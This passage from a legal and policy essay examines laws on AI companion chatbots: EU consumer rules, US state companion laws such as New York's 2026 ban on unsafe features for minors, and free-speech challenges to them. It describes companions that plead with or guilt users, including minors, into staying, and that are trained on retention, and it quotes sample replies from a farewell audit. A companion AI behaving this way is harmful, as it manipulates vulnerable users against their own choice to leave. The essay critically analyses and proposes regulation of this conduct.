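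Under the directive, a case against the plea to stay is realistic, and the farewell experiment is evidence that such replies change what people do. The case against the plea to upgrade is stronger because that plea leads directly to a purchase. National authorities acting together can fine a company for infringements that affect consumers in several member states, and the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those states.

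The Commission plans to fill some of the remaining gaps with a Digital Fairness Act. In its 2024 review of consumer law, it estimated that unfair online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. In 2025 it consulted on subjects including dark patterns, addictive design and virtual currencies, and it scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Parliament and member states would then have to agree on a text, so companion companies are unlikely to face the new rules for several years.

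## Writing a law against engagement features

American states are writing companion laws faster than the European Union is. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve states that have passed one. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. In October 2026, New York added a second, much stricter law, which bans a list of companion features for minors.

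Legislators have drafted these rules in four main ways, which differ mostly in what a regulator has to prove.

| Approach | Operative words | What the regulator must prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and reminders (New York 2025, California SB 243) | A notice "at least every three hours" | The notice did not appear | The companion can behave as before |
| Precautions (Washington and most other states) | "Reasonable measures" | The company did too little | Experts will disagree about what is reasonable |
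| Foreseeable capability (Connecticut) | "Reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" harm | The company should have seen the risk | Almost any language model can produce a bad reply |
| Prohibited features (New York 2026) | Listed outputs "at any point during" an interaction | The companion produced a listed output | The list includes harmless replies |

### Disclosures and reminders

New York's 2025 law, contained in *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, has applied since November 5, 2025. A company must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not talking to a human, though it need not do so more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the company must repeat the notice at least every three hours. California's SB 243 requires a similar three-hour reminder for users the company knows are minors, which must also suggest taking a break.

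New York's and California's AI companion laws differ more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* compares New York's maximum penalty of $15,000 a day with California's private right to sue, under which an injured person can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

These rules are easy to obey and check, but the reminder can miss very heavy users. A 15-year-old who talks to a companion in four 100-minute sessions each day would never see it, because no session reaches 180 minutes, even though the daily total is six hours and 40 minutes. If the law counted total daily use instead, the teenager would see reminders 80 minutes into the second session and 60 minutes into the fourth.

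Even if the law counted total daily use, the average Character.AI user, at about two hours a day, would not reach the threshold for a reminder. A drafter who wants reminders to matter should base the threshold on evidence of when use starts to displace sleep or school, and should specify how long a break must last before the count restarts.

China's internet regulator chose a shorter interval in its draft measures on human-like AI services, published for comment in December 2025. The draft called for a pop-up after two hours of continuous use, which would also miss the 100-minute sessions. A more useful provision would require companies that offer emotional companionship to provide an easy way out and stop the service promptly when the user asks to leave, whether by pressing a button or typing a keyword. An inspector could test that duty without deciding whether any particular reply was manipulative.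 The final version may differ from the draft, so anyone who borrows the provision should check the current Chinese text.

### Reasonable measures and foreseeable capabilities

Ten of the twelve state laws add duties for minors. According to Tobey and colleagues, these laws generally require "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit content, emotional dependence and manipulative engagement, such as offering points or rewards. Many also require parental controls. Most of the duties apply when the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate users' ages by "commercially reasonable" methods, although Georgia limits this to cases where the risk of sexually explicit material justifies it.

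A duty to take reasonable measures suits a technology that produces unpredictable replies. A company that trains its companion to accept a goodbye, tests it every month and fixes the problems it finds should avoid liability even if one character occasionally begs a user to stay. The regulator has the harder job, because it has to show what a careful company would have done, and the defendant will have its own experts. The farewell audit would help, because a regulator could cite Flourish's clean record as evidence that other companies can do much better.

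California has since made such disputes easier to settle. SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, makes companies assess how their products could harm children, show what they did to remove those dangers and have an independent auditor check the work (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The regulator can then ask why a company ignored a risk listed in its own assessment.

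Connecticut's approach is stricter. A company may not offer a companion to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, and the state lists more of these than other states do. The regulator doesn't have to find a child who received a harmful reply. But "capable of" is a demanding standard for a language model, which can produce almost any sentence if someone prompts it for long enough. Even Flourish's audit result does not prove that the app never pleads with users. The law's reach will depend largely on whether courts read "reasonably foreseeable" as covering only ordinary use or also every determined attempt to provoke the bot.

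Colorado's attorney general released proposed rules on August 11, 2026, which could shape how the state enforces its law. The rules were not final at the beginning of September, so companies should check for a final version before the law takes effect. In Congress, S. 4199 would place federal limits on compulsive use, but companies don't have to follow it unless it becomes law. Any such limit raises a problem of proof, because showing that a user could not stop requires evidence about their life, beyond a transcript of the companion pleading with them.

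### New York's twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), defines twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features". New York's legislature often amends a new law in the session after the governor signs it, so companies should check for changes before relying on the clauses described here.

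Some of the twelve prohibitions are uncontroversial, such as those against promoting suicide, encouraging a child to keep conversations secret and producing sexually explicit material. The others cover much of what makes a chatbot a companion.

**Simulated feelings.** The companion may not suggest that it is a real or fictional character that is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions". It may not imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, express personal opinions, or make emotional appeals. It also may not bring up the user's emotions except in direct response to the user. A character that tells a 14-year-old "I missed you today" breaks at least one of these rules. On its face, the first rule also prohibits a history program in which a pupil interviews a simulated Abraham Lincoln, because Lincoln is a human character.

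**Flattery.** The law bans outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" but defines neither word. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (January 2026), banned only outputs that put flattery above the user's safety. The first amended version removed that condition, which made the clause much broader while the legislature was narrowing other parts of the bill.

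**Memory.** The companion may not use information about the user's health, wellbeing or personal matters acquired more than twelve hours earlier "or in any previous user session". The session condition can be stricter than the twelve-hour limit people usually cite. If a child closes the app and returns ten minutes later, the earlier conversation may count as a previous session, which the law doesn't define. The companion that asks on Friday about Monday's job interview would break this rule if the user were 17. The company may still store the conversation. The clause concerns what happens during an interaction, so it probably doesn't stop the company from training its model on the messages afterwards.

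The law bans outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". This is the only clause that mentions engagement, and it is one of the weakest. It seems to measure the companion against the company's own guardrails, so pleading with users would not violate the clause if the company has no internal rule against it. The law's list of banned outputs also omits login rewards and levels, which other states treat as manipulative engagement.

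A companion that pleads with a user to stay is therefore more likely to break the rules on simulated feelings than the rule on engagement. The replies from the farewell study show what those rules cover.

| Reply when a minor says goodbye | Most relevant ban | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | Personal relationship; emotional appeal | Almost certainly |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | Emotional appeal | Probably |
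| Describes grabbing the user's arm | Suggesting the character is human or alive | Probably |
| "You're leaving already?" | Emotional appeal | Arguable |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | None clearly | Probably not |
| Carries on as if the user had not said goodbye | None clearly | Probably not |

The last three tactics made up about half of those the coders recorded in the audit. The promise of "one more thing" also kept people longest in the experiment. A law focused on emotional tactics can miss one that works through curiosity.

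### Age checks

The bans protect people under 18, but they also affect adults. A company may provide the listed features only if it doesn't know the user to be a minor and has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't one. Until it has checked a user's age, it must give that user the restricted version. This closes the gap in children's privacy law that lets companies benefit from not finding out how old their users are.

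Unless state regulations provide otherwise, a company can take a user's word about their age only when the user claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that does not rely on government identification or that lets the user remain anonymous to the company. The company must delete the information used for the check immediately afterward, unless another law requires keeping it, and may not use that information for anything else.

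The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo from New York's main business lobby, argues that this contradicts the bill's definition of a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. The drafting is awkward, and a company could try to argue that it has determined a user is "not a covered minor" because it knows nothing about the user. That argument should fail, because the section on age checks requires determining whether the user is a minor or an adult. The Business Council's objection to collecting sensitive data from every adult is stronger, although the duty to delete the data reduces the risk.

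### The return of the credulous consumer

The New York law also revives an old test from advertising law. One clause bans features that are "deceptive as to minors" about the companion's mechanical and non-sentient nature. The definition covers outputs that have "the capacity or tendency to deceive" or create "an atmosphere conducive to fraud", and it expressly includes "credulous and unthinking minors".

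The last phrase goes back to *Florence Manufacturing v. Dowd*, a 1910 trademark dispute between brush makers. The federal appeals court in New York wrote that the law protects the public, "that vast multitude which includes the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". The Supreme Court took a similar view of advertising in *Federal Trade Commission v. Standard Education Society*, a 1937 case about encyclopedia sellers. It wrote that laws protect "the trusting as well as the suspicious".

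The appeals court then applied its own phrase to advertising in *Charles of the Ritz Distributors Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Clark, 1944), a decision on a cosmetic called "Rejuvenescence Cream". The court repeated the phrase in 1959 in *Harsam Distributors, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, about a scent labelled "Perfume Essence — Compounded in France". A perfumer might have understood that only the essence came from France, but the court would not assume the same of an ordinary buyer.

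The phrase "capacity or tendency to deceive" comes from the same period. The FTC routinely found that a seller's practices had the "capacity and tendency to mislead and deceive", for example when a clothing company misdescribed the fibre in its garments. The agency did not need to find that any customer had been fooled.

New York's courts adopted this approach for state and city consumer law. In *Guggenheimer v. Ginzburg*, Cooke (1977) considered advertisements for an "authentic Webster's" dictionary at half its supposed list price. He wrote that courts should look beyond the average customer to people who "do not stop to analyze" but go by general impressions. The city did not have to show that anyone had been injured.

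The FTC adopted its reasonable-consumer test in 1983, and New York's highest court did the same for the state's general deceptive-practices statute in 1995. But courts continued to apply the older test to the state attorney general's separate fraud statute, Executive Law § 63(12). FindLaw's *People v. General Electric Company*, a 2003 decision, explains both tests. General Electric had told owners of defective dishwashers that the machines could not be repaired, when free rewiring was available. The court held that the statements were deceptive under both tests, so the choice of test did not decide the case. It added that the fraud statute protects credulous as well as average consumers and does not require bad faith. The New York Appellate Digest (2021) reports a later case that applied the same test to leases for credit-card equipment.

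(Lawyers should be careful with another case that looks useful. In the New York Court of Appeals' *State v. Gen. Motors Corp* (1979), about cars sold with another division's engines, the passage applying the "credulous" standard to the fraud statute comes from a dissent.)

The new law's definition closely follows the wording of the fraud-statute cases. The similarity is probably deliberate, since Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a supporters' fact sheet, describes the bill as written in partnership with Attorney General Letitia James.

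Suppose a companion displays a notice that its characters are fictional, and a character then tells a 16-year-old, "I'm as real as you are." In a federal deception case, the company could argue that a reasonable 16-year-old would not believe this after reading the notice. Under New York's definition, the attorney general only has to show that a credulous 16-year-old might believe it. The attorney general also does not have to show that the statement was material, which the modern test requires.

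The older test of deception applies to less of the law than its prominence suggests, because the law bans flattery, emotional appeals and the use of old personal information whether or not they deceive anyone. The test may matter most in future regulations, since the attorney general can add to the banned features any design feature that is deceptive to minors. She could use that power against the "one more thing" reply. If the company trained its character to promise something more whether or not it had anything to say, the promise would at least tend to deceive a trusting child.

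### What counts as a violation

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so 1,000 violations expose a company to

1,000 × $25,000 = $25 million.

That is nearly five months of Character.AI's revenue at its August 2026 rate. But the law does not specify how to count violations. Suppose an app sends two kinds of banned reply to 500 teenagers in New York, and each teenager receives each kind five times.

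| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each banned feature | 2 | $50,000 |
| Each feature provided to each user | 1,000 | $25 million |
| Each banned reply | 5,000 | $125 million |

The middle reading fits the text best, because the law forbids a company to "provide" unsafe features "to a covered user". A court could still choose another reading, and the argument over how to count broadcasts in the Hot Wheels case suggests that companies will contest the point. These penalties are maximums, and a judge may impose much less.

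The words "at any point" make the uncertainty more serious. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, relays the Future of Privacy Forum's concern that one unexpected output might create liability. A well-run companion that made an emotional appeal in only 1% of its replies to goodbyes would still make about 1,000 appeals a year if it answered 100,000 goodbyes from New York minors. A company with the same record in a state that requires reasonable measures would have a good defence.

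In addition to the penalty, the attorney general can ask a court to order the company to surrender its profits and to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For a company that has tuned its model on children's conversations, losing the model could cost more than the penalty.

### The critics and the sponsors

Business groups' main complaint is that the law applies to far more than companions. The final version replaced "advanced chatbot" with "covered AI companion" but kept the definition, which includes any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". ChatGPT meets that definition as easily as Replika does. The Business Council argued that the same wording would cover homework tools, language-learning apps and coding assistants.

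The legislature responded with an exemption for systems that only provide efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance and cannot discuss other topics. A coding assistant that refuses to discuss anything else might qualify. An algebra tutor might also qualify if a court treats tutoring as research or technical assistance, but the law has no separate exemption for education. A general assistant that helps with homework and also chats about football does not qualify.

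The Business Council warned that a tutor could not say "I think you did a great job on that answer". The final text does leave that possibility open, since the sentence is framed as an opinion and might count as flattery. The Council's claim that "How can I help you today?" would be an unsolicited emotional question is far-fetched. Brinsa describes a more troubling example from the Future of Privacy Forum. A child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The memory rule may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn the child.

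Writing for a technology trade association, Sepe (2026) argued in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* that vague definitions would discourage companies from offering useful AI to young people. He wanted the law to cover children under 13 instead of under 18. That would match federal privacy law but exclude teenagers, who account for most of the evidence of companion use among minors. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, also raised a First Amendment objection.

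The new law expressly leaves New York's 2025 law in place, although Sepe also saw a conflict between them. A company can post the notices the 2025 law requires and remove the features the new law bans. The two laws still fit together oddly, because the 2025 law treats unsolicited emotional questions as one of the defining traits of an AI companion, and the new law bans those questions for minors. A product that obeys the new law can hardly be a companion in the ordinary sense. Prohibiting companions for minors and leaving ordinary assistants under a lighter rule would have been more candid and probably simpler.

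The sponsors start their case with the conduct that the farewell study measured. Their memo, as Brinsa summarises it, describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them, and use the resulting guilt to keep them talking. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that Hochul objected to companies "peddling chatbots to kids" that pretend "to be their friend or more". On this view, simulated friendship is itself the hazard, so a company cannot remove it by adding a notice or making the chatbot more polite.

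The sponsors also answered several criticisms by changing the bill.

| Provision | January 2026 bill | First amended version | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot calling itself "I" or "me" | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Flattery | Banned if put above safety | Banned | Banned |
| Lawsuits by injured users under this law | Allowed | Removed | Removed |
| Model developers named as responsible parties | Yes | Yes | No |
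| Encouraging serious physical harm to others | Banned | Banned | Not on the list |

The first change was necessary, since a chatbot that cannot say "I found three results" is barely usable. The removal of private lawsuits matters more to companies. The attorney general alone decides which of the many technical violations deserve a case, and a sensible one will not sue over praise for an algebra answer. But companies must design their products to comply with the text, and cautious ones may withdraw tools from teenagers instead of relying on the attorney general's restraint. The final change in the table is hard to explain. The list no longer covers a companion that encourages a teenager to injure a classmate, though such a companion may break other laws.

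On balance, the critics are right about memory and flattery, where the law restricts helpful and harmful conduct alike. They are less convincing about simulated love and distress, because a homework assistant is no less useful if it cannot tell a child that it will be lonely without her. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A drafter can avoid much of that problem by regulating particular moments in a conversation.

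### A narrower rule about leaving

The moment with the best evidence is the goodbye. A rule for minors' accounts could combine New York's specific prohibitions with the Chinese draft's right to leave and the other states' tolerance for honest mistakes:

1. When a user says they are leaving, the companion may reply once. It may not ask them to stay, express distress or hint that they will miss something.
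2. The character may not send another message until the user returns.
3. The company may not train, instruct or select a model according to whether users keep chatting after a goodbye.
4. The company must test its companion's replies every month and keep the results. It has a defence if the rate of forbidden replies is below 1% and it promptly corrects the ones it finds.
5. Each user who receives forbidden replies on a given day counts as one violation, however many replies there are.

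If 300 independent test goodbyes drew no forbidden replies, the rule of thumb for clean audits would support a forbidden-reply rate below 1%, so even a small company could afford the testing. The ban on training would still apply to a company that passed, because an investigator could find the forbidden training target in its records before the model had learned to plead with users to stay.

The rule needs one exception, because a user who types "goodbye" may be about to attempt suicide. In that case, the companion should be free to ask them to stay while it directs them to help. All twelve state laws already require companies to have a procedure for detecting suicidal messages. The exception should apply only when that procedure detects one, and the company should log each use so that a regulator can check that it isn't using messages like "I'm worried about you" to keep teenagers online.

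## Testing a rule against free-speech law

In the United States, a company that objects to a companion law can ask a court to block it under the First Amendment, often before the law takes effect. Advertising rules have often survived such challenges because courts give commercial speech less protection, and broadcasting rules were also easier to defend because the airwaves were licensed. A companion needs no broadcast licence, and most of what it says isn't meant to sell anything. Rules on using the character to sell things are therefore much easier to defend than rules on how it expresses affection.

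### Why advertising rules survive

The Supreme Court first gave ordinary advertising constitutional protection in 1976, in a case about drug prices, because customers benefit from the information. A misleading advertisement has no such value, so a government may simply ban it. For other advertising, the Court set out a four-step test in *Central Hudson* (1980), a challenge to New York's ban on advertisements that promoted the use of electricity:

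1. The speech must concern a lawful activity and must not be misleading. If it fails this step, it has no protection.
2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it. New York's interest in saving energy qualified.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest. The Court accepted that advertising increased demand for electricity. In later cases it has asked for evidence that the harm is real and that the rule will materially reduce it.
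4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary. New York lost here, because its ban also covered advertisements for efficient devices such as heat pumps. Since 1989 the Court has required only a reasonable fit between the rule and its purpose, which need not be the mildest rule possible.

Lawyers call this intermediate scrutiny. When a law restricts fully protected speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny instead. The government must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way, and it usually loses.

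A state can also lose under the easier test, even when it is protecting children. In *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001), Massachusetts had banned outdoor advertising of cigars and smokeless tobacco within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The Court accepted the evidence that such advertising affected underage use, but it struck down the ban because it covered about 90% of the land in the state's largest cities and kept lawful information from adults. A legislature can avoid most of that problem with companion apps, because an app can apply a rule to minors' accounts alone.

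### Broadcasting's extra support

In *Red Lion* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld an FCC rule that made stations give airtime to people they had attacked. Its main reason was the scarcity of frequencies. Far more people wanted to broadcast than could, so the government had to choose among them and could attach conditions to the licences it granted. In 1978 the Court added that broadcasting reached into the home and was easily accessible to children.

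The Supreme Court declined to extend the scarcity argument to cable television in 1994 and refused to treat the internet like broadcasting in 1997. Companion apps are not scarce in the way broadcast frequencies are, since any number of companies can launch one. A legislature that copies the host-selling rule should therefore expect to defend it as a restriction on commercial speech, with evidence that the FCC never had to produce.

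### Whether a companion's words are commercial speech

The clearest commercial speech does no more than propose a transaction. For mixed cases, courts use *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), in which a condom maker wanted to mail informational pamphlets to households. The Court asked whether the pamphlets were advertisements in form, whether they referred to a specific product and whether the company had an economic motive. No single factor was enough, but the three together made the pamphlets commercial speech, even though one pamphlet was mostly about venereal disease.

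| What the companion says | Form of an advertisement? | Refers to a product? | Economic motive? | Commercial speech? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Upgrade and I'll send you a voice message" | No, but it proposes a sale | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| "You should try this herbal tea" (the tea's maker pays the app) | No, it looks like a friend's advice | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| "Please don't go" | No | No | Yes | Probably not |

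A company could argue that the upsell is inseparable from the character's story and so deserves full protection. In 1989, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from people who wanted to hold housewares demonstrations in student rooms and said their sales talk was bound up with lessons on running a home. The Court replied that a seller could easily do one without the other. Similarly, a companion can surely tell a love story without offering a subscription.

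If the companion hides the payment behind its tea recommendation, a state has a good argument that the speech is misleading and therefore unprotected. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, would prohibit such undisclosed promotion because users reasonably believe they are in a relationship and not a market. The company would answer that a label prevents the deception, and courts prefer labels to bans when a message is only potentially misleading. The state could then cite the book-choice experiment, in which labels made little difference.

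A companion's plea for the user to stay resembles commercial speech only in its profit motive, which novelists and newspapers also have. The plea might count as commercial speech if the user pays by the minute, as children did on the Easter Bunny's telephone line, because "stay a little longer" then invites a further purchase. A company that called its pleas advertising to bring them under the 1980 restriction on FTC rules would weaken its free-speech defense, because it would concede that they are commercial speech.

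### Whether a chatbot's output is speech at all

A regulator would escape most of these difficulties if chatbot output were not speech. When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her teenage son, the company's lawyers argued that its chatbot's output was speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". Courthouse News reports that she found the company had compared its product with protected media without explaining how it resembled them.

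Conway's order gives regulators only limited support. She was deciding a motion to dismiss, before either side had presented evidence, and she limited her conclusion to "this stage" of the case. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive what the chatbots said, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. The parties reported a settlement in January 2026, so the court never returned to the question, and the order does not bind other judges.

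TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) attacks the order as contrary to law and logic. Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* (2026) argues from the Supreme Court's decision on video games that many outputs easily qualify as speech. By contrast, Thayer's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) treats chatbots as interactive services that respond to individual users and have much weaker protection than a public forum. That distinction is hard to reconcile with the video-game case, because games also respond to individual players.

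*The Listener's First Amendment* points out that it is odd to let a company defend its users' right to receive speech when the court would not yet call what they receive speech. The article argues that the user's right should be enough to trigger scrutiny, whoever or whatever is speaking. Courts seem most likely to take this route, since they would not have to decide whether a language model can be a speaker. A drafter should assume that a companion's conversation has some protection, though a contrary ruling would make the rule easier to defend.

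### The Supreme Court cases on each side

*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is a precedent against regulation. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court applied strict scrutiny even though the law protected only children. It found that the state's studies showed at most a correlation between the games and aggression and did not prove that the games caused it.

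Companies defending AI companions would make the same point, and they could cite *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's legislative commission on technology (JCOTS). The report recommends legislation but acknowledges that there is little evidence of a general causal link between design features and emotional harm. The experiments on farewells and relationship-seeking design provide better evidence than that in *Brown* because the researchers assigned the replies at random. But the experiments tested adults, and the farewell study measured a delay of about a minute.

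In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of what doctors prescribed to tailor their sales pitches. The Court objected that the law singled out marketing and marketers, and it held that a state may not restrict speech merely because it might persuade. A company would use *Sorrell* to challenge a ban on training companions on retention data. The state could reply that it is regulating how a company builds a product for children, regardless of what the product says, but no court has settled that argument.

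In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a social media platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts. It left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) supports giving states more room to regulate. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. It applied only intermediate scrutiny because the state may keep such material from children and the burden on adults was incidental. The decision directly supports age checks for sexually explicit companions. It supports them less clearly for a character that merely says it is fond of the user, because children normally have a right to receive that speech.

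Lower courts disagree on how far *Paxton* extends. In June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio on its law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, see that decision as part of the spread of age checks beyond pornography. A week later a Nebraska judge blocked age checks and parental consent for social media but let the state require a dashboard where parents could monitor a child's posts and messages (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). New York's requirement to check every user's age before unlocking a companion's emotional features would face the same dispute.

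### The Ninth Circuit on addictive feeds

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an AI companion law, and no one seems to have filed a challenge to one. The most useful substitute is a federal appeals court's ruling on California's law limiting "addictive feeds" for minors on social media. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Nelson (2025), writing for a three-judge panel, assessed the law's clauses separately and reached different conclusions about them.

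The California law barred platforms from showing minors how many likes a post had received without a parent's consent. Nelson treated this as a restriction on content because a platform could show the post but not its like count. The clause failed strict scrutiny because California could instead have encouraged voluntary filters or educated families about them.

Another clause made minors' accounts private by default, so that only people connected to the child could see or answer the child's posts. The clause applied regardless of what anyone wanted to say, and it survived intermediate scrutiny as a sensible way to reduce screen time and habit-forming use. A rule requiring AI companions to end a conversation therefore has a better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge than a rule banning them from saying particular sentences.

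The ban on personalised feeds also stayed in force, because NetChoice, the trade group that sued, had not shown how each member's algorithm worked or how the law applied across the internet. Nelson did not hold that the ban was constitutional. He wrote that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions, and that one responding solely to how users behave probably is not expressive.

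A companion trained only on retention resembles the second kind of algorithm in how it learns which replies to favour, but unlike a feed, it also writes the words. To claim free-speech protection, its maker would want to show that staff deliberately shaped how the character says goodbye, but a regulator would want to prove the same thing in a manipulation case. Nelson deliberately left the question open, calling artificial intelligence "a doctrinal and factual question mark all its own".

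The trial judge blocked California's limits on notifications to minors, and the state did not appeal, so a rule against a companion's unprompted messages needs careful tailoring. Nelson also rejected the claim that "addictive feed" was too vague, because the law defined the phrase without relying on the word "addictive". New York bans "flattery" in companions without defining it, which leaves that clause more exposed to a vagueness challenge.

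A companion company could avoid NetChoice's main difficulty by suing over its own product, whose workings it can explain. Meta and TikTok sued California over their own products after Nelson's ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*.

### Other rulings and pending cases

Broader laws have fared worse. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against features that social media companies know could cause a user to attempt suicide, buy drugs, develop an eating disorder or become addicted. The judge found that the law restricted too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)). MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) reports that the two sides were still fighting over it in October 2026. Connecticut's companion law also defines what it bans partly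 by the harm that might follow, so the Arkansas case is relevant to defending it.

Virginia limited the time minors could spend on social media each day. Its attorney general argued that the limit protected children from addictive features and was a reasonable rule on the time and manner of speech. A federal court blocked it in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026). A daily cap on conversations with AI companions would invite the same free-speech challenge.

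Most of these decisions are preliminary injunctions. The judges found that the challengers were likely to win, but a full trial or an appeal could change the result. A challenger must also show that it needs urgent help. In September 2026 a federal judge refused a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block Minnesota's ban on technology that makes sexualised "nude" images of people. The judge found that the balance of interests heavily favoured the state (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and the judge counted the delay against it, which Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) laments.

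New York's ban on companion features for minors takes effect on January 1, 2027, so companies that want to block it have reason to act soon. They have been willing to sue the state over similar laws. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that NetChoice challenged the state's limits on addictive feeds in November 2026.

### Making a company disclose something

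The First Amendment also protects the right not to speak, but governments may require some disclosures from sellers. The leading case, *Zauderer* (1985), involved a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a seller's terms if the requirement reasonably relates to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. In 2018 the Court refused to apply that lenient test to a California law requiring clinics opposed to abortion to give notice about abortion services.

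In their comments on the FTC's steering statement, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation describe three possible levels of review. Courts are most lenient when a disclosure is part of a wider scheme that is not mainly about speech. They apply *Zauderer* to factual commercial disclosures and a stricter test to disclosures closely intertwined with protected expression. The groups admit that the boundaries between these levels are unsettled.

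Mandatory health warnings can be blocked on free-speech grounds. In November 2025, a judge in Colorado blocked a law that required social media companies to tell minors about the health effects of using their platforms. The judge applied strict scrutiny, according to Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025). NetChoice has since sued over warning labels in California and New York. In the New York case, it relies on the Colorado decision and argues that the state is making companies deliver the state's preferred message, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

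A companion law should therefore require companies to disclose only facts they cannot sensibly dispute. "We train this character partly on whether people keep chatting after they say goodbye" would probably qualify if true. "This character is designed to make you dependent" would not, because it states a conclusion the company denies.

### Four model clauses, ranked

Suppose a state adopts four clauses and a company challenges each one. The ranking below assumes that courts treat the companion's output as speech.

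| Rank | Clause | Likely test | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The app must tell users that the companion is an AI | *Zauderer* | Very good |
| 2 | The character may not advertise to minors | *Central Hudson* | Good |
| 3 | The character may not use guilt to keep a minor from leaving | Strict scrutiny, unless redrafted | Poor as written, about even if redrafted |
| 4 | The character may not simulate emotion with minors | Strict scrutiny | Poor |

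The first clause requires one short statement that is true of every companion. A company could object that *Zauderer* concerned advertisements, and that a notice in the middle of a story interferes with the fiction. The free-speech group FIRE also objects that blanket notices cover many ordinary exchanges that don't need one. The state can meet most of these objections by limiting the duty to companions and showing the notice on screen at the start of a session, outside the character's words. Requiring a reminder every few minutes would carry more legal risk.

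Under the second clause, an undisclosed sponsored recommendation has little or no protection, but an open offer of credits requires the full *Central Hudson* test. The product is lawful, and the state has a substantial interest in stopping companies from using a child's attachment to sell things. The evidence for the third step comes mainly from the host-selling and book-choice experiments. It is respectable but indirect, because neither experiment studied teenagers with a familiar companion. The clause does best on the fourth step, because the company can still advertise on its payment page and to adults.

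The third clause is harder to classify. A ban on appeals to guilt restricts speech by content, because an official has to read the reply and decide what feeling it conveys. The state would then have to prove a compelling need with the same experiments on adults and explain why a parental control or a prominent exit button would not be enough.

A redrafted clause could require the app to close the conversation without another reply when a minor says goodbye, and to send nothing more until the minor returns. Like California's private accounts, this requirement applies whatever the character would have said, so it stops "sleep well" and "one more thing" as well as "please don't leave me". The company still has to read the user's message to recognise a goodbye, but as Nelson noted, having to examine speech doesn't by itself make a rule content-based.

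The listener's right to be left alone could also support the redrafted clause. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them advertisements they found sexually provocative. The Court said no one has a right to press even good ideas on someone who does not want them. A teenager who has said goodbye has made a similar choice. Companies would respond that people often say goodbye without meaning it. For that reason, the app should let the user reopen the chat at once. The clause would still need an exception for suicidal messages.

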